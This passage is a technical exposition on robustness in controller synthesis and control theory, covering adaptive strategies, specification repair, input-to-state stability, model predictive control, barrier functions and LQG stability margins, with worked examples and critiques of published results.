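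Falling back to a lower tier works only if each environment model allows everything that the model above it allows. Otherwise, the lower tier's guarantee might not apply when the system switches to it. The upper controller must also stay within the behaviour that the lower tiers permit, even while its own assumption holds. For example, a top-tier arbiter that never reads the lock signal meets its own specification, because that specification assumes there are no locks. But it may have a grant active at the first locked step, which breaks the lock rule before a lower tier can take over.

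No monitor can detect when the arbiter should drop from the middle tier to the bottom one, because "always eventually free" is a liveness property. The arbiter doesn't need to switch, though, because the middle-tier controller never breaks exclusion or the lock rule, so the bottom tier's guarantee still holds.

### Taking advantage of the environment's mistakes

*Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) adapts to the environment without requiring a new assumption. It builds on robust LTL, which has five truth values, from 1111 down to 0000. An ordinary synthesis algorithm finds a strategy that guarantees some value against the worst possible environment, but that strategy need not achieve a higher value if the environment turns out to be less hostile.

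In one example, the system wants p to hold at every step. If the environment plays as well as it can, the system can secure at best 0011, which means that p holds infinitely often. But the environment can make a bad move that lets the system reach a state where p holds forever. An ordinary strategy may return to the start instead, because this still secures 0011, while an adaptive strategy goes to the better state and secures 0111, which means that p holds at every step from some point on.

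To find such moves, the controller tracks the best value it can still secure from the current history. Unlike the truth of a liveness assumption, this value depends only on the finite history and the rules of the game, so the controller can compute it exactly. Each bad move raises the value. There are only five values, so the environment can make at most four bad moves against an adaptive strategy. Nayak and colleagues prove that an adaptive strategy always exists and takes doubly exponential time to compute, as in ordinary LTL synthesis.

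They also study strongly adaptive strategies, which give the environment as much opportunity as possible to make bad moves. In the example, the system could avoid the point where the environment might make its mistake and still secure 0011, but it would then lose any chance of 0111. Not every game has a strongly adaptive strategy, but an algorithm can decide whether one exists and, if so, compute it.

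The adaptive strategy secures the best worst-case value from every history, so adapting carries no risk. But it benefits only from mistakes that the environment can no longer undo. Even if a door has opened every ten steps for a year, the environment could still close it forever at the next step, so the value the system can secure has not changed.

### Learning which liveness assumptions hold

Krishna and colleagues use such patterns. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner must keep visiting every room in an apartment, on the assumption that every door keeps opening. If one door jams, the ordinary GR(1) guarantee no longer requires the robot to clean any room.

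Before the robot starts, their method computes a library with one controller for each subset of the assumptions, so three doors require eight controllers. Each controller makes the robot visit as many rooms as possible if only the doors in its subset keep opening. It must also leave the environment able to fulfil all the assumptions, so the robot can't block a door.

At run time, a monitor for each door keeps a score w between 0 and 1 and a decay rate α. At each step:

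- if the door is open, w becomes 1 and α becomes λα, where λ is a fixed number below 1
- if the door is closed, w becomes (1 − α)w

The score therefore falls while the door is closed, but more slowly the more often the door has opened before. With the settings from the experiments, α = 0.5 at the start and λ = 0.9, a door that opens at every tenth step gives these values:

| Openings so far | Score lost per closed step | Score just before the next opening | Closed steps until the score halves |
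|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.005 | 2 |
| 20 | 6.1% | 0.57 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.26% | 0.98 | 269 |
| 100 | 0.0013% | 0.9999 | about 52,000 |

Krishna and colleagues prove that the score converges to 0 if the door stops opening, and to 1 if it keeps opening with some fixed limit on the gaps between openings. The monitor does not need to be given the limit. However, the last column shows that if a door jams after working reliably 100 times, the score takes tens of thousands of steps to fall by even half, which is a weakness in practice.

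The limit need not be fixed, since Krishna and colleagues show that the score still converges to 1 if the gaps grow more slowly than exponentially. Exponential or faster growth can prevent this convergence. With the settings above, if each gap were twice as long as the one before, the door would open infinitely often, but the score would eventually fall closer to zero in each gap.

The algorithm gives a subset of doors a high weight if every door in it has a high score and every door outside it has a low one. It turns these weights into probabilities and uses them to pick a controller at random at each step.

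The proof has to deal with a circularity, because the scores affect the robot's moves and the robot's moves can affect when doors open. A correction term of 1/ln(3 + t), where t is the number of steps so far, keeps the probabilities from becoming too extreme too soon, so long runs with a single controller keep occurring and the environment has time to respond to each. The theorem is that, with probability 1, the chance of picking the controller for the true set of assumptions converges to 1.

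The guarantee is limited because an early random choice can be irreversible. If the robot enters a part of the apartment that it cannot leave, the theorem guarantees only the best result available there. The advantage is that computing the library takes singly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees, whereas the known method for a single fixed controller with comparable properties takes doubly exponential time.

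### Measured results

Krishna and colleagues tested a prototype, Grace, on 12 small problems with two or three assumptions and guarantees each. Grace was faster than the fixed-controller method on 8 of them. On the largest scheduling problem, Grace took about 46 minutes, while the other method timed out after an hour. On the simplest problems, Grace was up to five times slower.

In simulations, the probability of picking the right controller rose above 99% and stayed there after an average of 72 to 274 steps, depending on the problem. The published formulas do not allow such fast convergence. After 200 steps, the correction term limits the weight of the right subset to about 9.6, while at least one wrong subset always keeps a weight of about 0.68 or more. The probability therefore cannot exceed 94% at that point, and reaching 99% would take more than 10²⁰ steps. The prototype presumably uses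 a different correction term, so its measured speeds are not good evidence of how fast the published algorithm converges.

### When the environment is adversarial after all

The theorem itself assumes that the environment is not adversarial. In particular, as long as the robot leaves the environment a way to fulfil all the assumptions, which doors keep opening must not depend on what the robot does. The simulated environments all settled on a fixed set of assumptions, so the experiments did not test what happens otherwise.

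Another of Krishna and colleagues' examples shows how this can fail. In each round, the system puts down a penny, heads or tails. The environment sees it and then either puts down its own penny or sits out the round. The guarantee is that the pennies match on heads infinitely often and on tails infinitely often, assuming that the environment plays each side infinitely often.

A fixed strategy can satisfy this specification against every environment. It plays heads until there is a match, then tails until there is a match, and so on. If the environment always plays the opposite side, the strategy plays heads forever and never gets a match. The conditional guarantee is still true, because the environment has violated the assumption about it.

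The adaptive strategy does worse by this standard. After it plays heads for a while and the environment plays only tails, it switches to tails to try to match. The environment then switches to heads, and the cycle repeats. The environment therefore plays both sides infinitely often, which satisfies both original assumptions, but there is never a match. The conditional guarantee excludes only this combination of satisfied assumptions and no matches.

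An adaptive controller can therefore lose the guarantee it started with, even when every original assumption holds. Krishna and colleagues prove two properties without the new assumption: the controller leaves the environment a way to fulfil all the assumptions, and the score of a door that stops opening falls to zero. A designer who chooses this method has to decide whether an environment that reacts to the controller is less likely than a jammed door. It seems reasonable to assume so for a vacuum cleaner, but not for a system that someone may want to attack.

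### Repairing the arbiter's specification

A designer can also change the specification to fit what the environment did and synthesize a new controller, instead of switching between controllers. Georgescu and colleagues apply this to the arbiter after a trace in which the bus is locked at the first step. They report that an earlier method, by Buckworth and colleagues (2023), dropped both the assumption that the bus is never locked and the lock rule. The resulting arbiter could ignore the lock signal and grant access while the bus was locked.

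Georgescu and colleagues suggest two weaker assumptions that they say would preserve every guarantee. One is that the bus is free whenever a master has a grant. This is logically equivalent to the lock rule, so it makes the environment responsible for what the arbiter is supposed to ensure. If the bus is locked forever just after a request, an arbiter that obeys the lock rule never serves the request, even though the assumption holds. If the arbiter grants the request anyway, it breaks the lock rule and the assumption at the same step, so the plain implication still holds.

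The other suggestion, that the bus is always eventually free, does solve the problem. The arbiter waits until the bus is free and then serves the masters in turn, so it can meet all its original guarantees. However, a monitor cannot detect a violation of "always eventually free", though it can detect a violation of "never locked".

### Which repair to prefer

Several repairs are usually possible, so Georgescu and colleagues propose rules for choosing between them. They prefer the repair with stronger guarantees when the assumptions are equivalent, and the one with stronger assumptions when the guarantees are equivalent. If neither set of guarantees implies the other, the rules do not rank the repairs.

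The preference for stronger assumptions is unusual, because a system that assumes less works in more environments. Georgescu and colleagues argue that a single observed violation is little evidence about what else the environment might do. Weakening an assumption too far in one direction can mean that accommodating a later violation requires giving up a guarantee. In their example, the original assumption is "always a". Weakening it to either "always, a or b" or "always eventually a" would keep every guarantee, but weakening it to "always eventually, a or b", which covers both, would not.

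This argument works only if the designer can repair the specification again after each new violation. On the arbiter, the rules would rank "the bus is free at every step after the first" above "the bus is always eventually free", since both preserve every guarantee. A second locked step would then break the new assumption too. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that their search is too slow to use at run time, so they recommend predicting violations and preparing repairs in advance. For a repair prepared in advance, the weaker assumption seems better.

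They compared their method, which learns how to weaken individual formulas, with a simpler one that only deletes them.

| Case study | Specifications examined by the learning method | Guarantees after deletion | Guarantees after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 831 | Some lost | All kept |
| Lift | 21 | All kept | All kept |
| Traffic (single) | 12 | Some lost | All kept |
| Traffic (updated) | 21 | All kept | All kept |
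| Mine pump | 4,571 | Some lost | Unclear |

The learning method produced the preferred repair in all five cases, but Georgescu and colleagues set the rules for which repair was preferred. In the lift and updated traffic cases, its only advantage was a stronger assumption. The search also grows quickly, and the mine pump has only three variables.

### Who decides which guarantee to weaken

The mine pump must run when the water is high and must stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original assumption is that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no controller can follow both rules. Georgescu and colleagues report this case inconsistently. Their table lists all the original guarantees as preserved, but their discussion describes it as the only case with preferred repairs that weaken a guarantee.

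Deleting either rule makes the specification consistent again. Without the methane rule, the synthesized controller runs the pump all the time, and without the water rule, it never runs the pump. A better repair weakens the water rule so that the pump must run when the water is high and there is no methane. A similar change to the methane rule would run the pump in an explosive atmosphere whenever the water was high. Neither resulting set of guarantees implies the other, so choosing between the two changes on logical grounds is impossible. The choice requires someone who knows what the variables mean and can see that an explosion is the greater danger.

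Georgescu and colleagues therefore want an algorithm to keep both options and leave the decision to a person who understands the mine. They also note that in a large industrial system, the people responsible may not know the specification well enough to rank hundreds of guarantees. Krishna and colleagues avoid ranking by maximizing the number of guarantees that hold. This makes sense when each guarantee is that a certain room gets cleaned, but in the mine it would give flooding and an explosion equal weight. If the controller has to respond within seconds, someone has to rank the guarantees before the mine opens.

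## Bounding the system's error by the size of the disturbance

The mine needs a ranking because its pump is either on or off, but many physical systems can respond more gradually. If the wind turns slightly colder, a heating system can let the room fall slightly below its target temperature, without a monitor or a change of controller. Control theory has a standard way to prove that the error stays small when the disturbance is small.

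### Stability with and without a disturbance

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes. Let x be the difference in degrees between a room's temperature and its target, and let x′ be its rate of change per hour. A simple heating and cooling system might produce

x′ = −ax

with a = 0.5. A room that is 6 degrees too warm then cools at 3 degrees per hour, and one that is 2 degrees too warm cools at 1 degree per hour. The error shrinks in proportion to e^(−at) and tends to zero. Engineers call the target asymptotically stable if small initial errors stay small and all initial errors eventually die out.

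Now suppose that open windows and sunshine add a disturbance u, so that x′ = −ax + u. The solution is

x(t) = e^(−at)·x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−a(t−s))·u(s) ds

Each push from the disturbance fades at the same rate as the initial error. If u never exceeds d in either direction, the integral is at most d/a, so

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−at)·|x(0)| + d/a

If the disturbance can change the temperature by up to 1 degree per hour, the long-run error is at most 1/0.5 = 2 degrees. After four hours, an initial error of 6 degrees contributes only about 0.8 degrees. A constant disturbance of 1 degree per hour brings the error to 2 degrees, where the system's correction cancels the disturbance, so no smaller long-run bound is possible.

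### Input-to-state stability

The control theorist Eduardo Sontag extended this type of bound to nonlinear systems in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization* (1989). A system is input-to-state stable (ISS) if there are functions β and γ such that, for every starting state and every bounded disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest disturbance up to time t)

The first term depends on the initial error and decays to zero over time. The second is zero when there is no disturbance and rises continuously with the disturbance's size. For the room, the second term is γ(d) = d/a.

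The definition of input-to-state stability (ISS) covers disturbances of 1 and of 100, with a different error bound for each, and contains no assumption such as "the disturbance never exceeds 1". The degradation function for long-run loss satisfies g(d) ≤ γ(d), so an ISS system degrades gracefully.

A single violent gust permanently raises "the largest disturbance so far", but it need not loosen the bound for the rest of the flight. An engineer can apply the definition again from the moment the gust ends, with the state at that moment as the new starting state. The gust's effect then appears only in the first term, which fades with time. For the same reason, the error tends to zero whenever the disturbance does, as Rawlings (2025) points out in *Nonlinear model predictive control*.

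If the error x of one ISS system is the disturbance for another, the pair is also ISS. For example, if a second room obeys y′ = −by + x, its long-run error is at most d/(ab).

However, the definition requires only that some γ exist, so even γ(d) = 1,000,000·d would qualify. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, presents this as a deliberate choice to ask whether gains exist, not what their exact values are. An engineer who needs to know whether a light wind causes an error of a centimetre or a kilometre has to compute γ. For stable linear systems there is an explicit formula, which gives a gain of 1/a for the room.

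### Systems that are stable only when undisturbed

Every stable linear system is ISS, but stability without a disturbance is not enough for nonlinear ones. Consider

x′ = −x + xu

where the disturbance multiplies the state. This is the same as x′ = (u − 1)x, so its behaviour under a constant disturbance is easy to read off.

| Constant u | Equation | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x′ = −x | Tends to zero |
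| 0.5 | x′ = −0.5x | Tends to zero, more slowly |
| 1 | x′ = 0 | Never changes |
| 2 | x′ = x | Grows without limit |

No finite γ(2) exists, so the system is not ISS. Its guarantee works like a threshold guarantee with the threshold at 1. *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) calls such a system ISS with respect to small inputs.

Sontag's 2002 lecture, *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives a worse case:

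x′ = −x + (x² + 1)u

The system x′ = −x + (x² + 1)u also reduces to x′ = −x without a disturbance. But if the disturbance u = 1/√(2t + 2) fades to zero, one solution, x = √(2t + 2), still grows forever. By the time the disturbance has fallen to 0.1, x has reached 10. A small constant disturbance c drives the state to infinity from any starting point above roughly 1/c. The guarantee is therefore brittle over all starting points, though a small disturbance does little harm if the state starts near zero.

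The equation comes from an ordinary control design. The original system is x′ = x + (x² + 1)u, and the feedback u = −2x/(x² + 1) cancels the nonlinear part to leave x′ = −x. If the actuator, the device that applies the control, adds an error d, the system multiplies that error by x² + 1. Sontag's remedy is to add −x to the feedback, which gives

x′ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d

For large x, the cubic term outweighs the disturbance. If d stays at 1, the state now settles at about 0.57 from any starting point, whereas with the first feedback it grows without bound.

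Sontag proved that if some smooth feedback stabilizes the system and the control enters the equation linearly, a designer can find a feedback that makes the system ISS against actuator errors. As with the repeated nonce, much of the brittleness comes from the design. However, at x = 10 the redesigned feedback applies a control of about −10.2, roughly fifty times as large as the original's −0.2. A real motor has a maximum force, so the improved guarantee may not extend that far from the target.

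### Limiting the total disturbance

The system x′ = −x + xu does have a weaker property, integral input-to-state stability. Here the bound depends on an integral of the disturbance over time, not on its peak. If the total disturbance, ignoring sign, is at most D, then

|x(t)| ≤ e^D·e^(−t)·|x(0)|

If u is 2 for three time units and zero afterwards, the error grows by a factor of e³, about 20, and then decays to zero. The integral property thus suits violations that are large but brief. Sontag reports that systems of this type, in which the disturbance multiplies the state, have this property exactly when they are stable without a disturbance.

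A robot arm that can rotate and extend shows why the distinction is useful. A common controller steers the arm towards a desired position and works well when that position is fixed, but certain bounded changes in the desired position can cause a resonance that makes the motion grow without limit. The arm is therefore not ISS. It still has the integral property, so command signals that die out quickly enough cannot destabilize it.

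### Predictive controllers with no tolerance at all

Model predictive control is common in industry, especially in chemical plants. At each step, the controller measures the state, uses a model to plan the sequence of future inputs that minimizes an objective function, and applies only the first input. The usual stability proof assumes an exact model and no disturbances.

*Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) gives examples in which arbitrarily small disturbances cause a controller with such a proof to fail. Teel explains in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that these disturbances can keep the state a fixed distance from the target forever.

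A system with two coordinates, p and q, shows how this can happen. Let r be the distance from the target (0, 0). The input u lies between 0 and 1, and one step changes the coordinates to

new p = p(1 − u), new q = ru

The controller plans two steps ahead and requires each plan to end at the target. If p is not zero, the only such plan is to apply u = 1, which sets p to zero, and then u = 0. If p is already zero, u = 0 reaches the target at once. The table compares an undisturbed run with one in which a disturbance adds 0.001 to p at every step.

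| Step | Undisturbed (p, q) | Disturbed (p, q), rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| 1 | (0, 5) | (0.001, 5) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0.001, 5) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0.001, 5) |

The disturbed state never gets any closer, because p is never quite zero and the controller therefore keeps restarting its two-step plan. A disturbance of a billionth would have the same effect.

The cause is a discontinuity. When p reaches exactly zero, the input jumps from 1 to 0, and the cost of the best plan jumps too. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), an earlier paper by the same group, states that a total lack of robustness requires a discontinuity in both the control law and the optimal cost. This lack of robustness can arise when the problem restricts which states are allowed, or when short plans have to end at a fixed point. It does not occur for linear systems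 with convex constraints, where any point between two allowed points is also allowed.

A guarantee can be robust despite a discontinuity. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, study a system in which an input u adds u to the first coordinate of the state and u³ to the second. The controller must reach (0, 0) in three moves. From (3, 3), three moves of −1 are enough. From a point just below (3, 3), no similar plan works and the controller needs something like −4, −4 and 5, so the cost jumps. But a single move always takes the state into a region away from the line where the cost jumps, and the gap between the region and the line widens with distance from the target. A small disturbance can therefore push the state across the line only close to the target, where the jumps are also small. Allan and Rawlings prove that the controller is robust.

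Designers can also include the disturbance in the plan. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) does this to give a threshold guarantee that the constraints hold for every disturbance up to a stated size. A second feedback loop keeps the state in a tube around the planned path.

### How far a disturbance can push a system out of its safe set

Stability concerns a target, whereas many safety requirements concern a boundary. Suppose a drone must stay at least 10 metres from a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 10, so that the drone is safe when h ≥ 0. A controller can keep it safe by ensuring that

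h′ ≥ −ah

The drone may approach the boundary, but only at a speed that falls to zero as it gets there. A function h is called a control barrier function if some control can always meet such a condition.

If wind can reduce h′ by up to d, the condition becomes h′ ≥ −ah − d. At h = −d/a, the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall any further. A drone that starts in the safe set therefore always satisfies

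h ≥ −d/a

With a = 0.5 per second and wind of up to 1 metre per second, h stays above −2, and the drone stays at least 8 metres from the wall. If the drone must stay 10 metres away, the designer can set the boundary at 12 metres. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, note that engineers often added such buffers but had no method for estimating how large they should be.

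Raising a reduces the loss but lets the drone approach the boundary faster, so it needs stronger brakes. At 20 metres from the boundary, the drone may fly towards it at 10 metres per second if a = 0.5, and at 40 metres per second if a = 2.

Kolathaya and Ames call a set input-to-state safe if a disturbance can only push the system into a slightly larger set, whose size depends on the disturbance. Safety without a disturbance does not ensure this. In their example, x′ = −x + x²u and the safe set is x ≤ 2. With no control or disturbance (u = 0), x moves towards zero and stays safe. But starting from x = 2, a constant disturbance of u = 1 gives x′ = 2 initially, and x goes to infinity.

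An added control of −x² pushes back hardest where the disturbance has the most effect. With this control, x provably stays below 2 + d²/4 for a disturbance of size d, or below 2.25 when d is 1. This bound is cautious, because at x = 2, the edge of the original safe set, the system and its new control pull the state back at a rate of 18, while the disturbance pushes it outwards at a rate of only 4d. The state therefore cannot leave the original safe set unless d exceeds 4.5.

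*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes graceful degradation part of the definition by requiring the larger set to shrink back to the original one as the disturbance bound goes to zero. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the method to humanoid robots.

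### From a disturbance to a logical specification

The same calculation can show how much disturbance a temporal-logic specification tolerates. For the linear system x′ = −ax + u, the gap between a disturbed and an undisturbed trace starts at zero and satisfies the same equation. A disturbance of size d therefore never moves the trace by more than d/a.

Suppose the undisturbed trace has a robustness value of 0.8, so any signal less than 0.8 away from it also meets the specification. The specification then holds for every disturbance with d/a < 0.8, or

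d < 0.8a

With a = 0.5, this allows disturbances of up to 0.4. If the specification consists of simple thresholds on x, the guarantee weakens gradually for larger disturbances. The robustness value is still at least 0.8 − d/a, so a disturbance of 0.5 could lower it to no less than −0.2.

A short time limit raises the tolerated disturbance, because the effect has less time to build up. Over T time units, the disturbance moves the trace by at most (d/a)(1 − e^(−aT)). If a = 0.1 and the specification covers 10 seconds, the tolerated disturbance rises from 0.08 to about 0.127. Nonlinear systems need a more careful calculation, because ISS limits the distance from the target, not the distance between two traces.

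*Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) defines a system's resilience as the largest disturbance under which it still satisfies its specification. For discrete-time linear systems, the paper computes this exactly for some specifications, such as staying in a safe set for a fixed time. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* extends the idea to signal temporal logic (STL) and aims for a lower bound on resilience. In one test, an autonomous car must stay at least 3 metres from a fire truck at a crossroads. The computed tolerance is a speed disturbance of 2.09 metres per second. In simulation, a disturbance of 3 metres per second caused a collision.

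Some of the other published values cannot be right. One specification requires a motor's current to stay at or above zero for 20 seconds, and the reported resilience is 0.2089. But with the published parameters, a constant disturbance of −0.2 makes the current follow roughly x′ = −2x − 0.2, so it falls below zero within a second and settles near −0.1.

In another example, the state must spiral into a small square and stay there for 5 seconds, and the reported resilience is 0.0396. A disturbance of that size that rotates in step with the spiral keeps the state at least 0.079 from the centre. The corners of the square are only 0.071 from the centre, so the state never enters the square. The method checks only traces that deviate by a fixed multiple of the computed bound, so it leaves out those that swing from side to side, even though well-timed disturbances can do more harm than steady ones.

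In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) search for the controller with the highest resilience. They find exact solutions for linear systems with linear controllers when the specification requires the state to stay within flat-sided regions, which may change over time. For nonlinear systems and more general specifications, they optimize over sampled disturbances, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

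## How much model error a feedback loop tolerates

These resilience figures all depend on the equation for the undisturbed system being correct. An error in that equation differs from an outside disturbance because feedback can amplify the error until the system becomes unstable.

Consider a chemical reactor in which warmth speeds up a reaction that gives off heat, so the temperature runs away if nobody controls it. Let x be the number of degrees above the target, x′ its rate of change per hour, and u the effect that the heating and cooling system is supposed to have. The model is

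x′ = x + mu

where m is the true strength of the heating and cooling system relative to its design value. The designer assumes that m = 1 and chooses u = −3x, which gives x′ = −2x. As in the heated room, a constant disturbance then causes a long-run error in proportion to its size, here half a degree for each degree per hour, and the loop remains stable.

Now suppose deposits in the pipes reduce m to 0.3. The equation becomes x′ = x − 0.9x = 0.1x, so any deviation doubles about every 7 hours. The missing cooling acts like a disturbance of 2.1x. Because this disturbance grows with the deviation it causes, a bound on outside disturbances doesn't cover it.

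### Gain margin and phase margin

A microphone near its own loudspeaker howls when the sound returns at full strength and in step with the original. To find out how close a control loop is to this point, an engineer can imagine cutting the loop, sending in a sine wave and comparing it with the wave that comes back.

The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's signal can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. In the reactor, this factor is m, and the loop is stable for every m above 1/3.

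The phase margin is the extra delay the wave can undergo before it returns in step, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. In the reactor, a wave with a period of 2.2 hours returns at its original size, 70.5 degrees short of being in step. An extra delay of 26 minutes in the cooling system would bring it into step, and the temperature would oscillate without dying out.

Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote military specifications that require flight control systems to have such margins, which must allow for model errors, changes in the environment, manufacturing tolerances, wear and mistakes in maintenance.

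### An optimal controller with full measurement

The linear-quadratic regulator is the controller that minimizes a total cost over time for a linear model. For the reactor, the cost could be the integral of qx² + u², where a larger q puts more weight on temperature errors. The optimal controller is u = −kx with

k = 1 + √(1 + q)

so the choice u = −3x is optimal for q = 3. The loop is stable if m > 1/k. Since k is always more than 2, every controller of this kind tolerates a halving of m, and none has an upper limit on m.

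A similar result holds for systems with many states and several control inputs, if the controller measures every state. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that such regulators tolerate any gain from one half to infinity in every input channel at once. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended the analysis to phase and showed that the regulators tolerate shifts of up to 60 degrees in each channel.

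These numbers come from an inequality that Kalman proved for optimal regulators. In a loop with one input, let L be the factor by which a wave of a given frequency changes on its way round, before the minus sign of the feedback. The wave reproduces itself exactly when L = −1. Kalman's inequality states that L, a complex number, is at least 1 away from −1 at every frequency. If the distance is always at least α, the loop tolerates

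- gains from 1/(1 + α) to 1/(1 − α), or
- phase shifts of up to arccos(1 − α²/2).

With α = 1, these are gains from 1/2 to infinity and shifts of up to 60 degrees. With α = 0.5, they shrink to gains from 0.67 to 2 and shifts of up to 29 degrees.

The guarantee covers changes in either the gains or the phases of all channels at once, but not in gains and phases together, as Lehtomaki and colleagues point out. They also note that real systems always have more lag at high frequencies than Kalman's inequality allows, so α is below 1 in practice. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, state the margins on the condition that the cost contains no product of state and control.

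### The same controller with an estimator

Engineers can rarely measure every state, so they often add a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing states from noisy measurements and a model. The combination is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It minimizes the expected cost if the model and the assumed noise are correct. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *16.31 Feedback Control Systems* (2010) call its guaranteed stability "great news."

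That guarantee is for the model. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins remain when the model is slightly wrong, and the whole abstract reads "There are none." His example has two states:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

The controller measures only x₁, with some noise, and w is a random disturbance. The design minimizes the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal control u is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and predicted x₁, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and σ is the strength of w relative to the measurement noise.

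If the controller could measure both states, the loop would be stable for every m above 2/f. Since f is more than 4, that again allows any gain from one half to infinity. With the filter, which still uses m = 1, stability requires both

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

When f = d = 10, which corresponds to q = σ = 60, the first condition becomes 101 > 100m, so the loop is unstable if m is greater than 1.01. The second becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so the loop is also unstable if m is less than 0.92. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a complete stability test gives a lower limit of about 0.93.

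| f and d | Stable gains with full measurement | Stable gains with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 0.4 | 0.915 to 1.04 |
| 10 | Above 0.2 | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| 100 | Above 0.02 | 0.99 to 1.0001 |

In the last row, an actuator that is 0.02% too strong makes the system unstable. A designer reaches that row by putting more weight on errors and assuming a stronger disturbance. Doyle notes that engineers had often regarded these choices as ways to make a design less sensitive. Milder choices help little, because f and d are always above 4, which keeps the upper limit below 1 + 1/16, or 1.0625.

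Each of these loops tolerates some error in m, so each has a threshold guarantee. But no threshold holds for all LQG designs, so the designer has to calculate the margin for each one. The optimization compares controllers only by their performance at m = 1. A controller that fails at m = 1.01 can therefore be optimal, so optimality is not evidence that a controller tolerates model error.

The problem also appeared in practical studies. Safonov and Fan report that an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. They blame too little attention to margins for this and for a disappointing study of a fighter aircraft.

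Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise instead of the real noise. In his example, if the designer assumes that the noise w enters only the second equation and is extremely strong, the margins approach those of full measurement, but the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise.

### Errors in several loops at once

An aircraft has many control loops. The military specifications that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote called for testing each loop separately, with the others at their design values. But a change in altitude or speed alters the effect of every control surface at once.

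A small model error can destabilize a system that appears to have large stability margins. In one example, two loops each have the equation x′ = −x + u and the feedback u = −x, and the second control also affects the first state, with strength b. The system is stable for every b, and the usual diagram suggests an infinite upward gain margin and a phase margin of 106 degrees. But if the first control also has a small effect ε on the second state, which the model leaves out, the system becomes unstable when bε > 4. With b = 1,000, any ε above 0.004 is enough.

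The diagram does not show this because it depends on a determinant, and b does not appear in the determinant of the original system. Lehtomaki and colleagues use the smallest singular value of a matrix that describes the loops. This value measures how far the matrix is from one that would make the system unstable. For b = 1,000, it is about 0.004 at low frequencies, which shows that the system is close to instability.

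### The small-gain theorem

Gain and phase margins each cover one simple family of errors, while the small-gain theorem covers a much larger set of models with a single test. Zames and Sandberg developed the theorem in the 1960s for nonlinear systems, and Safonov and Fan recall that in 1975 it was still an "exotic plaything" for specialists.

The first step is to separate the real system into two parts, the closed loop as designed and a block that contains only the model error. Each part takes the other's output as its input. The gain of a part is the largest factor by which it can amplify the overall size of a signal. Under the small-gain theorem, the whole system is stable if both parts are stable and the product of their gains is less than 1. This is because a signal shrinks on each trip around the loop, so the sum of all its returns is finite, as in a geometric series.

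In the reactor, we can write m = 1 + δ. The error block receives u and returns δu, so its gain is |δ|. The rest of the loop follows x′ = −2x + δu, with u = −3x, so its gain from δu to u is 3/2. The system is therefore stable if |δ| < 2/3, which means m is between 1/3 and 5/3.

The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit is too cautious for a constant m, because the reactor tolerates any larger value. The theorem also covers strengths that vary over time and errors that affect fast signals more than slow ones, as long as the error block's gain stays below 2/3. In Doyle's loop with f = d = 10, the gain of the rest of the loop is at least 100, so the theorem allows an error of at most 1%.

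The same test can cover performance as well as stability. Safonov and Fan credit Doyle, Wall and Stein with the idea of adding a fictitious error block that represents the performance requirement. If the enlarged system passes, the requirement holds for every model in the set.

### The structured singular value

The small-gain theorem is often too pessimistic when a system has several separate errors, because it treats them as one block in which any input can affect any output. Suppose a system has two uncertain components, δ₁ and δ₂. The rest of the loop amplifies the second component's output by 10 on its way to the first, and reduces the first component's output to a tenth on its way to the second. A signal that travels all the way round is multiplied by

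δ₁ × 10 × δ₂ × 0.1 = δ₁δ₂

so the system is stable if both errors are smaller than 1. The small-gain theorem uses the largest gain, 10, and guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. An error of 0.1 could indeed cause instability if it fed the first component's input into the second component's output. If the components are physically separate, no such connection exists.

The structured singular value, written μ, accounts for this. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that has the known structure and makes the loop unstable. In the example, μ is 1 for separate errors and 10 for a single unrestricted block.

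Computing μ exactly is difficult in general, so engineers usually calculate an upper limit on it by rescaling the signals. In the example, measuring the first component's signals in units ten times as large changes the gains from 10 and 0.1 to 1 and 1, and the small-gain theorem then gives the right answer. Safonov and Fan report that the best rescaling gives the exact value for up to three errors of a standard type. With more errors, the calculated margin is still safe but may be smaller than the true one.

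### Adaptive controllers and neglected dynamics

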